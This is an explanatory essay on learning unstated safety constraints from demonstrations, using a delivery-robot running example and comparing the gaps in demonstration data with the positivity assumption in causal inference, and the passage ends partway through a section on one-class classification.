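# Why constraints learned from demonstrations fail in states the demonstrator never visited

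## Learning constraints from demonstrations, and the positivity assumption

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an unstated rule from recordings of someone who already follows it. The recordings are called *demonstrations*, and whoever or whatever produced them is the *demonstrator* (much of the literature says "expert"). The usual purpose is safety. A car or a drone should stay within the limits that a competent human respects, including those the human has never put into words. But recordings of a careful driver don't show what happens beyond a limit, and they may also leave out long stretches of acceptable road. Statisticians who study cause and effect face the same kind of gap in their data when a group of patients never received the drug under study. They call the assumption that there are no such gaps *positivity*, and they have worked out in some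 detail what goes wrong when it fails.

### Acting under a constraint

Most work on the subject models behaviour as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a *state* s, takes an *action* a, collects a *reward* r(s, a) and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the present state and action. For a robot that delivers parcels inside a building, the state might be its position and that of the nearest person, the action might be its speed and direction, and the reward might be its progress towards the delivery point. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

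A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit ε on how much cost the policy may run up. Apart from a term that favours randomised policies, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Because the constraint limits only the expected cost, a policy can satisfy it and still hit people. Suppose a collision costs 100 and ε is 1. A policy that collides in one run out of 200 has an expected cost of 0.5 (leaving discounting aside), which is within the limit. A constraint of this kind is *soft*. If costs are never negative and ε is zero, the policy may not incur any cost on any run that has a positive chance of happening, and the constraint is *hard*. A speed limit near people is most naturally a hard constraint. *Learning Unknown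 Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the hard form directly and requires c(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step with probability one.

One more quantity links the two halves of the problem. The *occupancy* of a policy measures how often, on average, it visits each state and action, with early visits counting for more:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

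A policy's expected cost is, up to the factor 1 − γ, the average of c(s, a) weighted by the policy's occupancy, so a state-action pair with zero occupancy adds nothing to the total, whatever its cost. The *demonstrated region* is the set of state-action pairs where the demonstrator's occupancy is above zero, which statisticians call the support.

### Why learn a rule that someone could write down

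Learning constraints from demonstrations is useful for rules that people follow well but have trouble stating. If the building manager knows the right speed limit, an engineer can just type it in. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway. A short gap between cars is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but not in bad weather when cars are moving fast, so no single number covers both. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, make the same point about tailgating, which is hard to define formally, although drives that avoid it are easy to collect. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, describe this kind of information as "tacitly contained" in what the expert does.

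A machine trained to copy the demonstrator's actions, without learning a rule, makes small errors that carry it off the demonstrated path, where it makes larger ones. The copied behaviour also transfers poorly to a place with different dynamics. Learning a penalty and subtracting it from the reward can fail too, as a small example from Liu and colleagues shows. The shortest route to a goal earns 10 and passes through a state the demonstrator avoids; the second-shortest earns 9 and bypasses that state. A learned penalty of 1.5 on the avoided state explains the demonstrator's choice, since it lowers the shortest route's reward to 8.5. If the second route becomes slower and earns only 8, the machine with the penalty takes the shortest route through the avoided state, while a machine that had learned "never enter this state" would still go round. For a safety rule, people usually want the machine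 to go round.

Inverse constraint learning therefore keeps reward and constraint separate. The learner receives the demonstrations, the reward function and, in most versions, a way to predict or simulate the results of actions, and it must recover the constraint. It assumes that the demonstrator obeyed the constraint and otherwise pursued the reward reasonably well. The reward has to be known because many pairs of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour. Even with a known reward, more than one constraint can fit. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the task as a search for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable, and Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020) built on that formulation in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A partly separate tradition in control engineering works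 from the mathematical conditions that an optimal path must satisfy, and usually needs to know the system's equations of motion.

Researchers disagree about what data the learner should use. Zhang and colleagues object that many methods let the machine explore during training, and so break the constraint it is trying to learn. The main earlier method that avoids exploration still needs a second set of recordings, from policies that may violate the constraint, and collecting these around people may be unacceptable. Their own method uses only safe demonstrations, supplemented by violations simulated with a learned model. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also starts from safe demonstrations, with the stated aim of assessing safety and acting safely even in states outside their support.

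### From a learned constraint to a safety monitor

A constraint is useful at run time once some component checks behaviour against it. Such a *safety monitor* judges, while the system operates, whether a state or action is acceptable, and may block it or raise an alarm. Yang and Sibai build one in two stages. They first learn a constraint function from demonstrations and use it to label the states in simulated runs as safe or unsafe. From those labels they train a *control barrier function* B, a function that should be positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. While the system runs, its ordinary controller proposes an action. The monitor replaces it with the closest action for which

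(rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set B may fall; at the boundary, where B is zero, it may not. An action that already satisfies the inequality passes unchanged.

In simulation, the approach worked well on easy systems and less well on a harder one. A point robot steering around a circular obstacle never collided and reached its goal in 80.6% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a monitor trained on the true safety labels. A quadrotor collided in 17.1% of runs, or 9.3% without a shortcut that saves training time, compared with 1.5% with true labels. With two earlier methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor collided in about 66% and 75% of runs.

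Yang and Sibai require the demonstrations to sufficiently cover the state space outside the true forbidden set. In their point robot example, the demonstrations lacked this coverage because they clustered around the obstacle, so the learned constraint also marked open space further away as forbidden. Causal inference explains more exactly what such a coverage condition does.

### Potential outcomes and positivity

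Suppose doctors want to know whether a new drug changes the risk of relapse compared with the standard one. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), what would happen on the new drug, and Y(0), what would happen on the standard drug. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], depends on both outcomes, but each patient takes only one drug, so one outcome is always unobserved.

Three assumptions make it possible to fill in the missing half. Consistency says that a patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the drug that the patient took. *Unconfoundedness* says that among patients with the same recorded characteristics X, the choice of drug is unrelated to the potential outcomes, as if a coin had decided it. (The same assumption also goes by the names ignorability and exchangeability.) The third concerns the *propensity score*, e(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics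 x receives the new drug. Positivity, or overlap, requires

0 < e(x) < 1

for every x that occurs in the population. Many analyses need a stricter version, in which e(x) stays at least some fixed distance away from both ends. Given all three assumptions, the average outcome if everyone took the new drug is

E[Y(1)] = Σₓ E[Y | new drug, X = x] · P(X = x)

and everything on the right-hand side comes from observable data. In the vocabulary of Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the quantity is then identifiable: one can write it as a function of the distribution of the observed data.

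The formula needs an average for every x, so it fails when a group is untreated. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives illustrative counts for 246 people, sorted by two yes-or-no characteristics, V and W. The paper leaves the two actions and the outcome abstract, so the example here uses drugs and relapses to make the counts easier to read.

| Group | Relapsed on new drug | Relapsed on standard drug | Share given new drug | Difference in risk |
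|---|---|---|---|---|
| V yes, W yes | 18 of 50 (36%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 0.75 | −5 points |
| V yes, W no | 11 of 26 (42%) | 9 of 38 (24%) | 0.41 | +19 points |
| V no, W yes | 11 of 25 (44%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 0.25 | +24 points |
| V no, W no | 0 of 0 | 7 of 15 (47%) | 0 | undefined |

In the last row, nobody took the new drug. Its relapse rate in that group could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the effect could be anywhere between −47 and +53 points, and nothing in these counts favors one value over another. The other rows are a poor guide because even the direction of the effect differs among them.

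The missing rate matters less for the population average, because the group is only 15 of the 246 people. Changing the rate from 0% to 100% moves the average effect only from about +10 to about +16 points, ignoring sampling error. Somebody setting national drug policy could perhaps accept that uncertainty, but a doctor treating a patient from the last row needs to know the effect for that group. A safety monitor is in the doctor's position because it has to assess the current state, not an average over states.

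Trying to satisfy unconfoundedness can also undermine positivity. Recording more characteristics makes it more believable that similar patients differ only by chance in the drug they received, but also makes the choice of drug more predictable, which pushes propensity scores towards 0 and 1. The problem is worse when decisions are made in sequence. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, point out that the number of possible treatment sequences grows exponentially with the number of time points. A robot makes ten decisions in the first moments of a trip, and even if each is only yes-or-no, they allow 1,024 sequences.

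### Structural gaps and random gaps

The last row might be empty because nobody in that group can ever receive the new drug, which is a *structural gap*, or because people in the group occasionally receive it but none of them happened to land in the sample, which is a *random gap*. Zivich and colleagues call these violations of deterministic and stochastic positivity, and they connect the first with identifiability and the second with estimability. If the gap is structural, even unlimited data would leave the quantity undetermined without further assumptions, but if it is random, more data could in principle determine it, though this sample does not.

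Whether a gap counts as structural is partly a matter of judgement, as examples from Zivich and colleagues show. The effect of pregnancy on heart disease "for everyone living in the United States" has a clear structural gap, since many people cannot become pregnant. Penicillin for patients with a known penicillin allergy is less clear-cut. Hospitals make mistakes, so the probability of treatment is not exactly zero, yet Zivich and colleagues are willing to call the gap structural. Bonvini and colleagues describe a gap where treatment is certain. Some people on probation must attend counselling as a condition of their release, so their propensity score is one and there are no comparable people who did not attend.

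Bonvini and colleagues also note that positivity is the only one of the three assumptions that is in principle testable. The test is limited, because the counts show that a cell is empty but not why. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined populations that produce the same table. In one, members of the last group can never receive the new drug; in the other, each has a 1% chance of receiving it. They describe the second case as bad luck, but an empty cell is the likely result, because with 15 people it would occur about 86% of the time. Telling the two cases apart requires background knowledge, such as from a prescribing rule or a conversation with the doctors.

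A larger sample may fill a random gap, at least when the recorded characteristics take only a few values, but it will never fill a structural one. To deal with a structural gap, one has to change the question, change the population it is about, or bring in an assumption from outside the data.

### A speed limit that nobody wrote down

The two vocabularies line up fairly closely. A patient's characteristics correspond to the state, the choice of drug to the action, and the propensity score to the demonstrator's policy π(a | s). Positivity then means that the demonstrator had some chance of entering every state and taking every action the learner will have to judge. The learner is in a worse position because medical records include good and bad outcomes, whereas demonstrations normally don't include constraint costs, only the assumption that every demonstration kept the constraint.

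A demonstrator who always obeys a hard constraint has zero probability of breaking it, so every forbidden state and action lies in a structural gap. Positivity therefore fails for exactly the states and actions that a safety monitor must recognise. Not every state in a structural gap is forbidden, however, because a demonstrator may have no reason, or no means, to enter some safe states.

In the delivery robot example, an operator steers the robot past people in corridors, and the robot must learn from the recordings how fast it may go when someone is near. No one has stated a limit. The 200 recorded passes were all at speeds between 0.4 and 1.2 metres per second, with only five above 1.1, and none harmed anyone. One day the robot is running late, and its planner proposes to pass a person at 1.6 metres per second, roughly a brisk walking pace.

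The recordings contain no passes at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot has to decide what to conclude about that speed without knowing why. The motor may have had a cap at 1.2, or the operator may have known that anything faster was dangerous. If so, the gap is structural, and another ten thousand passes under the same conditions would not fill it. But the operator may also go faster occasionally, and the recordings may have missed it by chance. If one pass in a hundred normally exceeds 1.2, a run of 200 passes will include none that do about 13% of the time. Even for speeds the operator did use, the evidence is thin above 1.1, where there are only five passes.

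## Why the data cannot say what holds in unvisited states

The constraint affects the recordings only through the operator's behaviour, so two constraints that lead to the same behaviour produce the same recordings. If the operator would have driven the same way whether the constraint allowed or forbade passing a person at 1.6 metres per second, even a better learning algorithm could not determine from the recordings whether the robot may do so.

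### Two constraints, one set of recordings

Let F be the set of state-action pairs that the true constraint forbids. The demonstrator follows the policy π that earns the most reward while avoiding F. For simplicity, assume π is unique. Now let G be any set of state-action pairs that π never visits, and consider a stricter constraint that forbids both F and G.

1. Every policy that obeys the stricter constraint also obeys the original one, because it stays out of F.
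2. The policy π obeys the stricter constraint, because it enters neither F nor G.
3. Under the original constraint π beat every permitted rival. The stricter constraint only removes rivals, so π still wins.
4. A demonstrator under the stricter constraint therefore follows π too, and the recordings have exactly the same probability distribution.

The learner may also know the reward and the dynamics, but these are the same under both constraints. Any method therefore has the same chance of reaching a given conclusion about G under either constraint, so no method can be usually right under both. This holds for any sample size. The argument also applies to a soft constraint when the change raises the cost of unvisited pairs, since those pairs add nothing to the expected cost of π.

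G can be arbitrarily large. A constraint that forbids every state the demonstrations don't cover will always fit them, so Liu and colleagues call it a "trivial solution".

Loosening a constraint, by contrast, can change the demonstrations. If part of F becomes permitted, new policies become available, and if one of them earns more than π, the demonstrator would have used it instead. So demonstrations can rule out constraints that forbid something the demonstrator did, and constraints so loose that a reward-seeking demonstrator would have done something else, but they can't be used to distinguish between the constraints that remain.

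Suppose the delivery robot's operator gained nothing from going faster than 1.2 metres per second, perhaps because parcels leave on a goods lift with a fixed timetable and 1.2 was always fast enough to catch it. Before seeing any recordings, an engineer considers five possible limits, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and gives each a probability of 20%. Five of the 200 passes were faster than 1.1, which eliminates the limit of 1.0. The other four limits predict the same passes, so each now has a probability of 25%. The probability that 1.6 is allowed has risen from 40% to 50%, and another ten thousand passes would leave it at 50%. That figure depends on the engineer's starting probabilities. A colleague who started with more weight on 1.2 and 1.4 would end with a lower figure, and more recordings of this kind would not change either one.

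If going faster had benefited the operator, the engineer would expect to see some faster passes under a limit of 1.8, so their absence would be evidence against that limit. The strength of this evidence depends on how sure the engineer is that the operator wanted to go faster.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove a case of this that matters in practice. A driver takes a car through a forest, and the true constraint is not to hit a tree. A fast car one metre from a trunk has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can save it. The set of states from which failure is inevitable, together with the failures themselves, is called the *backward reachable tube*. A driver who avoids trees and a driver who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies, since nobody can enter the tube and still miss the tree. Safe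 drives alone therefore can't show which rule the driver had in mind, and the answer would matter for a car with better brakes, which could safely enter part of the old tube. (The same paper gets further by assuming a demonstrator who randomises over everything permitted.)

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, show that even an unlimited supply of optimal demonstrations can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the edge of a forbidden area, where Δx is the farthest a trajectory can move in one step. Their learner looks for trajectories that obey every known rule and do better on the demonstrator's objective than the demonstration. An optimal demonstrator would have taken such a trajectory if it were allowed, so the trajectory must break the unknown constraint somewhere. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, the learner has to know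 that all the other states on the trajectory are safe. It can't know that for a state deeper inside the forbidden area, because any trajectory that reaches the state has to cross other forbidden states on its way in.

A robot that moves at 1.2 metres per second and logs its position ten times a second has a Δx of 12 centimetres. If the forbidden area is a square two metres on a side, at least 77% of it stays undetermined. The true share may be higher, depending on what the demonstrator was minimising. In a small grid world, Chou and colleagues end with three candidate forbidden sets that no task could distinguish. A robot may not need to know about the interior if it can only enter through a fully learned edge, but a robot that covers 30 centimetres per step can land beyond that edge.

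### The match with positivity, term by term

| Causal inference | Constraint learning | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded characteristics | State | Where the robot and the nearest person are |
| Treatment | Action | Speed of the pass |
| Potential outcome | Whether that action in that state would break the constraint | Whether a pass at that speed would be acceptable |
| Propensity score | Demonstrator's policy | How often the operator chooses that speed there |
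| Group that never received the treatment | Visited state in which the demonstrator never took the action | Passing a person at 1.6 |

The drug example exactly matches the case of an action that the demonstrator never took in a state it did visit. The operator passed people in this corridor 200 times but never at 1.6, just as none of the 15 members of the last group was on the new drug. Again, we have no cases to average, and methods that weight each case by one over its propensity score would have to divide by zero.

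This gap is widest when the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, because the demonstrator then never takes any other action there. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) studies the parallel problem of learning a reward and shows that, with data from such a demonstrator alone, the learner can be certain only of rewards that make the demonstrator's action the best immediate choice in each visited state. A reward under which the demonstrator gives up something now for a later benefit might also be right, but checking it requires knowing where the other actions lead, which the data don't show.

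A state that the demonstrator never reached is a harder case. Suppose the building has a basement that the operator never visited. Every corridor there has zero occupancy, including ordinary ones. In a study with a single decision, positivity covers only the characteristics that occur in the population, and basement states don't occur. Applying the results to the basement means carrying them over to a different population, which, as Zivich and colleagues mention, needs its own positivity assumption.

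Over a sequence of decisions, the basement becomes a positivity failure of the familiar kind. The probability of reaching a state s is a sum over all the routes that lead to it:

P(reach s) = Σ over routes [ P(first state) · Πₖ π(aₖ | sₖ) · P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) ]

The sum is zero only if every route to s includes a step with probability zero. Some steps have probability zero because they are physically impossible, such as driving through a wall. But if the robot could physically reach s from one of its usual starting points, the demonstrator's policy must give probability zero to at least one action on every physically possible route. Here that action is pressing a button, and because the demonstrator never presses it, the data include no states from an entire floor.

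The learner also has less information about the basement than about the corridor, where its recordings at least show how the robot moves and how people react to it. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), which deals with learning rewards, shows that data from a fixed policy leave the dynamics outside that policy's support undetermined "even in the limit of infinite samples". The same applies to a constraint learner that has to estimate the dynamics from its recordings.

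Small probabilities cause trouble too, because they multiply. To judge a new policy over a whole journey directly from data, one needs recordings in which the demonstrator happened to make all the same decisions. If the operator picks the new policy's action with the same probability at each step, independently, this is how many of 200 recordings would be expected to match throughout:

| Decisions in the journey | 99% agreement per step | 90% | 50% |
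|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 | 70 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 121 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 73 | 0.005 | practically 0 |

With 90% agreement at each of 50 decisions, about one recording is left, and an estimator that weights by inverse probability would multiply it by 194. Bonvini and colleagues warn that such products of small probabilities make estimates unstable even when positivity holds by design.

These numbers apply in full to rules about whole journeys, such as a cap on the total time spent close to people. A rule that depends only on the present state and action needs less data, because many routes may lead to the same state and the demonstrator has to take only one of them.

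### Where the comparison breaks

Unlike medical records, demonstrations all have the same outcome, because nobody broke the constraint. Bonvini and colleagues say that regression estimators in general can hide high variance by extrapolating, but that this introduces bias. When the outcome is constant, extrapolation hides the variance completely, so a regression fitted to the demonstrations will predict no violations at 1.2, 1.6 or 6 metres per second, with no sign of uncertainty.

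The learner therefore has to get its examples of violations from somewhere other than the demonstrations. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) uses an approach from a branch of machine learning that deals with a single labelled class. The demonstrations are the labelled examples of feasible behaviour, and trajectories from the learner's current policy are unlabelled examples, some feasible and some not. The method first selects some of the unlabelled states as reliably infeasible, then trains an ordinary classifier on those states and the demonstrations. Because the infeasible examples come from a selection rule, the quality of the result depends on that rule.

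Another difference is that the gap in the data depends on the outcome. For a medical example, Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, describe a treatment that doctors can't use in some patients because of their age, other illnesses or family history. If doctors withhold a drug where they expect harm, the patients who did receive it will make it look safer than it would be for everyone else. This is normal in constraint learning, because the constraint itself keeps the demonstrator out of the states it forbids.

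The data can fail to show what holds in unvisited states even without confounding. If the recorded state is complete, it determines whether a pass at 1.6 is acceptable, so no hidden factor can influence both that and the operator's choice. If the operator could see a wet floor that the recordings don't show, there is also confounding. Because the constraint shapes the operator's policy, avoidance is a clue to the constraint, but an ambiguous one, since the operator has also avoided the harmless basement.

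Ring and Schomaker (2025) argue in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* that structural gaps, where the probability is truly zero, are extremely rare once the research question makes sense. By their reasoning, giving penicillin to an allergic patient is very unlikely but not impossible, and a human operator will eventually slip and pass someone at 1.6.

That is probably true of operators, but it doesn't help much with demonstrations. If the slip happens once in 100,000 passes, 10,000 passes have only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if a slip is recorded, the learner treats every demonstration as satisfying the constraint, so it takes the slip as proof that 1.6 is allowed. If somebody notices the slip and removes the recording, the data again contain no violations. The slip helps only if somebody labels it as a violation, and then the data are no longer just safe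 demonstrations.

### Why deployed systems reach the gap

These gaps in the data wouldn't matter if the machine stayed in states the demonstrator had visited. Lazzati and colleagues make this point about rewards: a learner doesn't need to know what the expert would do in states that neither the expert nor the trained policy reaches. In their mathematical setting, the trained policy stays within the expert's states because it is exactly optimal and starts from the same states under the same dynamics. Real systems meet those conditions less often.

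The oldest worry, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed around 2010, is that copying errors compound. Suppose a machine imitating the operator has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated region, and never returns once it leaves. It spends about 0.5 steps outside on average in a journey of 10 steps, and about 37 in a journey of 100. Making the journey ten times as long multiplies the time outside by about 70, because a machine that leaves early stays outside for all the remaining steps. For small error rates, the expected time outside grows roughly with the square of the journey's length. Recovery would slow this growth, but demonstrations rarely show how to recover from states the demonstrator never entered.

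*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) describes the problem for racing cars, which have to drive close to their limits to be competitive, so a small deviation in the wrong direction can violate a constraint. The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learned policy drives and the expert then supplies the right action for the states the policy reached. This adds data where the errors lead, but it requires repeatedly running an imperfect policy on real hardware, which Cao and colleagues call costly.

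A machine that plans for reward under a learned constraint can leave the demonstrated region without making any copying error. Suppose a planner considers 500 shortcuts, all of them forbidden and all faster than the best permitted route. The learned constraint is 99% accurate on them, so it wrongly permits each one with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that it permits at least one shortcut, which the planner will then take. Real errors tend to cluster, which changes the number but not the direction of the effect. A constraint only affects the plan where breaking it would increase reward, so a search for high reward finds the places where the learned constraint is wrongly permissive.

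*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations* identifies the same pressure inside a common formula for learning constraints. The formula makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to

exp(total reward) × Π φ(s, a)

where φ is the estimated probability that a step is safe. As *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* points out, a φ near 0.5, meaning that the learner has no idea, may not be enough to keep the machine away. Take a fully demonstrated route with a reward of 9 and φ equal to 1 throughout, and an alternative with a reward of 10 that crosses one unknown state with φ = 0.5. The unknown state halves the weight of the alternative, but the extra unit of reward multiplies it by 2.72, so a machine choosing between the two takes the unknown route 58% of the time. If the extra reward is 3, it does so 91% of the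 time. The formula can also be too cautious. A trip of 100 steps, each with φ = 0.99, gets a safety factor of only 0.37.

Incentives can change as well. The operator gained nothing from driving faster than 1.2, so the recordings are consistent with a limit of either 1.2 or 1.8. The late robot does gain from driving faster, so the choice between those limits now affects how it drives.

### Which gaps more demonstrations would close

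If the operator sometimes passes people at 1.6 and the sample missed it by chance, more recordings will eventually capture it. If it happens once in 100 passes, about 300 recordings give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it happens once in 10,000 passes, you need about 30,000 for the same chance.

No sample contains every speed, because speed is continuous and a pass at exactly 1.137 may never recur. Zivich and colleagues point out that a larger sample doesn't remove random gaps once any recorded characteristic is continuous. Some model has to connect nearby values, and even a flexible model needs assumptions. When they apply a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to their 246 people, a minimum of ten people per endpoint gives propensity scores close to those of a simple logistic model. With a minimum of five, the forest can return a zero for the group with the empty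 cell, and the calculation fails. Whether the gap appears in the same data therefore depends on a setting the analyst chooses.

Getting data from the basement requires different trips, because more recordings of the same ones would never reach it. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) proves that a learner can always learn that a safe state is safe, because some safe and optimal demonstration passes through it. The proof shows that such a demonstration exists, but it will be recorded only if someone gives the operator a task that leads there. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the choice of task by repeatedly picking new start and goal states for which a demonstration should reduce the uncertainty about the constraint. In terms of positivity, a new task changes the demonstrator's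 policy, so an action that had probability zero may now have a positive probability.

If the robot's motor cannot go faster than 1.2, no choice of start and goal will produce a pass at 1.6. A faster motor might, if 1.6 is safe and the operator has a reason to go that fast.

If a speed of 1.6 is forbidden, a careful operator will not demonstrate it on any task or with any motor. New tasks can still provide indirect evidence of the constraint if they give the operator a strong reason to go faster and the operator doesn't.

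## First view: forbid whatever was not demonstrated

Some researchers deliberately adopt the "trivial solution" of forbidding everything outside the demonstrated region. Demonstrations are evidence that certain behaviour is safe, they reason, and a machine that has to be safe should keep to the behaviour it has evidence for. In the words of Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, a robot "should only visit states that the supervisor knows are safe to visit". They don't claim that all other states are dangerous, only that some may be. They also consider a halted run strictly better than a collision, because someone can often reset the robot and try again. (Stopping has costs of its own, which depend on where the robot stops.)

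This view requires safe demonstrations, but they needn't be optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know what reward the demonstrator was pursuing. That is an advantage when learning from human drivers, who have different destinations and habits that nobody recorded.

### Convex Constraint Learning

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the most carefully worked-out version of this view, a method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning. The method starts from several policies that obey the same unknown constraints while pursuing different unknown rewards.

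1. An engineer chooses *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state and action, such as whether a car is over the speed limit. The method assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features, c(s, a) = φ · f(s, a), with unknown weights φ.
2. The learner represents each demonstrated policy by its expected features over a whole run, f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]. With two features, a policy becomes a point on a sheet of paper.
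3. The learner draws the *convex hull* of these points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. On paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
4. Each side of the hull is a linear inequality. The learner treats these inequalities as the constraints and uses an ordinary constrained learning algorithm to find the best policy for the new task inside the hull.

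Everything inside the hull is safe because mixtures of safe policies are safe. Take two policies whose expected costs J(π₁) and J(π₂) are both at most ξ, and toss a coin before each run to decide which one to follow. If π₁ comes up with probability λ, the expected cost is

λ J(π₁) + (1 − λ) J(π₂) ≤ λ ξ + (1 − λ) ξ = ξ

The cost depends only on the expected features, so any policy with the same expected features as the mixture has the same expected cost. The learner therefore doesn't have to flip a coin to choose between policies. The argument works for every constraint at once, and the learner doesn't need to know the weights, the limits or how many constraints there are.

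As a corollary, nobody can safely enlarge the hull without further assumptions. For any policy outside it, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. The sides of the hull are one such set. Every demonstrated policy obeys them, so any that was optimal under looser constraints remains optimal, while the policy outside the hull breaks at least one of them. Lindner and colleagues therefore call the hull *maximal*.

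### Two features and three demonstrations

Suppose the delivery robot's operator has three routines. An engineer describes each one by x, the percentage of time the robot moves faster than 1 metre per second, and y, the percentage of time it is within a metre of a person. The hull of the three routines is a triangle, given by x ≥ 10, y ≥ 10 and 4x + 3y ≤ 190.

| Policy | x | y | 4x + 3y | In the hull? |
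|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine A | 10 | 10 | 70 | Yes (corner) |
| Routine B | 40 | 10 | 190 | Yes (corner) |
| Routine C | 10 | 50 | 190 | Yes (corner) |
| New policy D | 20 | 30 | 170 | Yes |
| New policy E | 40 | 50 | 310 | No |
| New policy F | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Nobody demonstrated D, but it has the same expected features as a mixture of one sixth A, one third B and one half C, so it satisfies any constraint of the assumed form that all three routines satisfy.

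E is as fast as B and as close to people as C. The three routines fit a rule that caps each feature separately, at 40 and 50, which would make E safe. They also fit a rule that limits the combination, such as 4x + 3y ≤ 190, which would make E unsafe.

This view forbids F, even though F never goes fast and never comes near anyone, because the learner does not assume that less of a feature is safer. There could be a rule against dawdling and blocking the corridor, and the triangle's lower sides guard against breaking rules of that kind.

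With stronger assumptions, the learner can also identify policies that are certainly unsafe. Lindner and colleagues assume that each demonstration was exactly optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and that the demonstrator was not indifferent between all the demonstrations. Any such reward that makes B the best of the three routines ranks a policy with x = 70 and y = 6 even higher. The operator would have used that policy if the constraints allowed it, so the learner concludes that it is forbidden. E belongs to neither the safe set nor the unsafe set. The same reasoning would also lead the learner to classify the harmless F as unsafe, since any reward that favours A over B and C favours F still more. That conclusion is wrong because the assumption about the reward is false here: the operator used A instead of F because A delivers parcels, which neither feature measures.

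Forbidding everything outside the hull loses less reward as demonstrations accumulate. If the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, the expected loss goes to zero, though this can take many demonstrations. When the true safe set has ten corners, the bound for exactly optimal demonstrations guarantees at most a 5% chance of losing any reward only after about 1,060 of them. The number of corners can also grow quickly with the number of features.

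### Grid worlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested the method in 10 × 10 grid worlds with 20 goal cells, 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, and four constraints. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. In the first setting, the task stayed the same. In the second, the goals moved. In the third, the learner trained in a world where 20% of actions were random and then acted in one without randomness. The method returned safe policies in all three settings, and their reward approached the best a safe policy could earn as demonstrations were added. Methods that inferred a reward or penalty from the demonstrations broke the constraints.

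An idealised imitator that stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new task did exactly as well as the hull when only the goals moved. It became unsafe when the randomness was removed, because the same actions then led to different cells.

The other test was a simulated four-way junction, run with five random seeds. The learner had to limit speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. With about 200 demonstrations, it found policies with high reward. It also drove straight on after learning only from left and right turns, and drove among aggressive drivers after learning among defensive ones. Every policy the optimiser found inside the hull was safe. When it found none, mostly with small hulls, a fallback controller kept the car still before the junction and earned no reward. The reward-based methods usually avoided crashes but did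 not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

"Safe" has a weak meaning in this experiment. The true constraints limited collisions to fewer than 5% of steps and speeding to fewer than 20%. Because these constraints are soft, the theorem guarantees only that the policy meets them on average over its runs, not that any particular state is safe.

In one case, the average does determine what happens at each step. If no demonstrated policy ever collides, and collision is one of the features, then every point in the hull has an expected collision count of zero. A count can't be negative, so the probability of a collision must also be zero. This argument requires exact expected features, but a real learner has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Lindner and colleagues describe a cautious hull that allows for the estimation error, but with few runs it can shrink until it contains no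 policy.

### Learning what demonstrated states look like

A safety monitor has to judge single states, and another group of methods does this directly. *One-class classification* learns from examples of only one category and treats anything unlike them as outside it. When applied to constraints, it models the demonstrator's behaviour and forbids whatever is unlikely under that model.

Lee and colleagues use a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around the demonstrated states and gives each state a score g, positive inside the boundary and negative outside. They fit a separate boundary for each time step because states that occur only at the start of a task make up a tiny share of a long recording, and a single boundary might leave them out.

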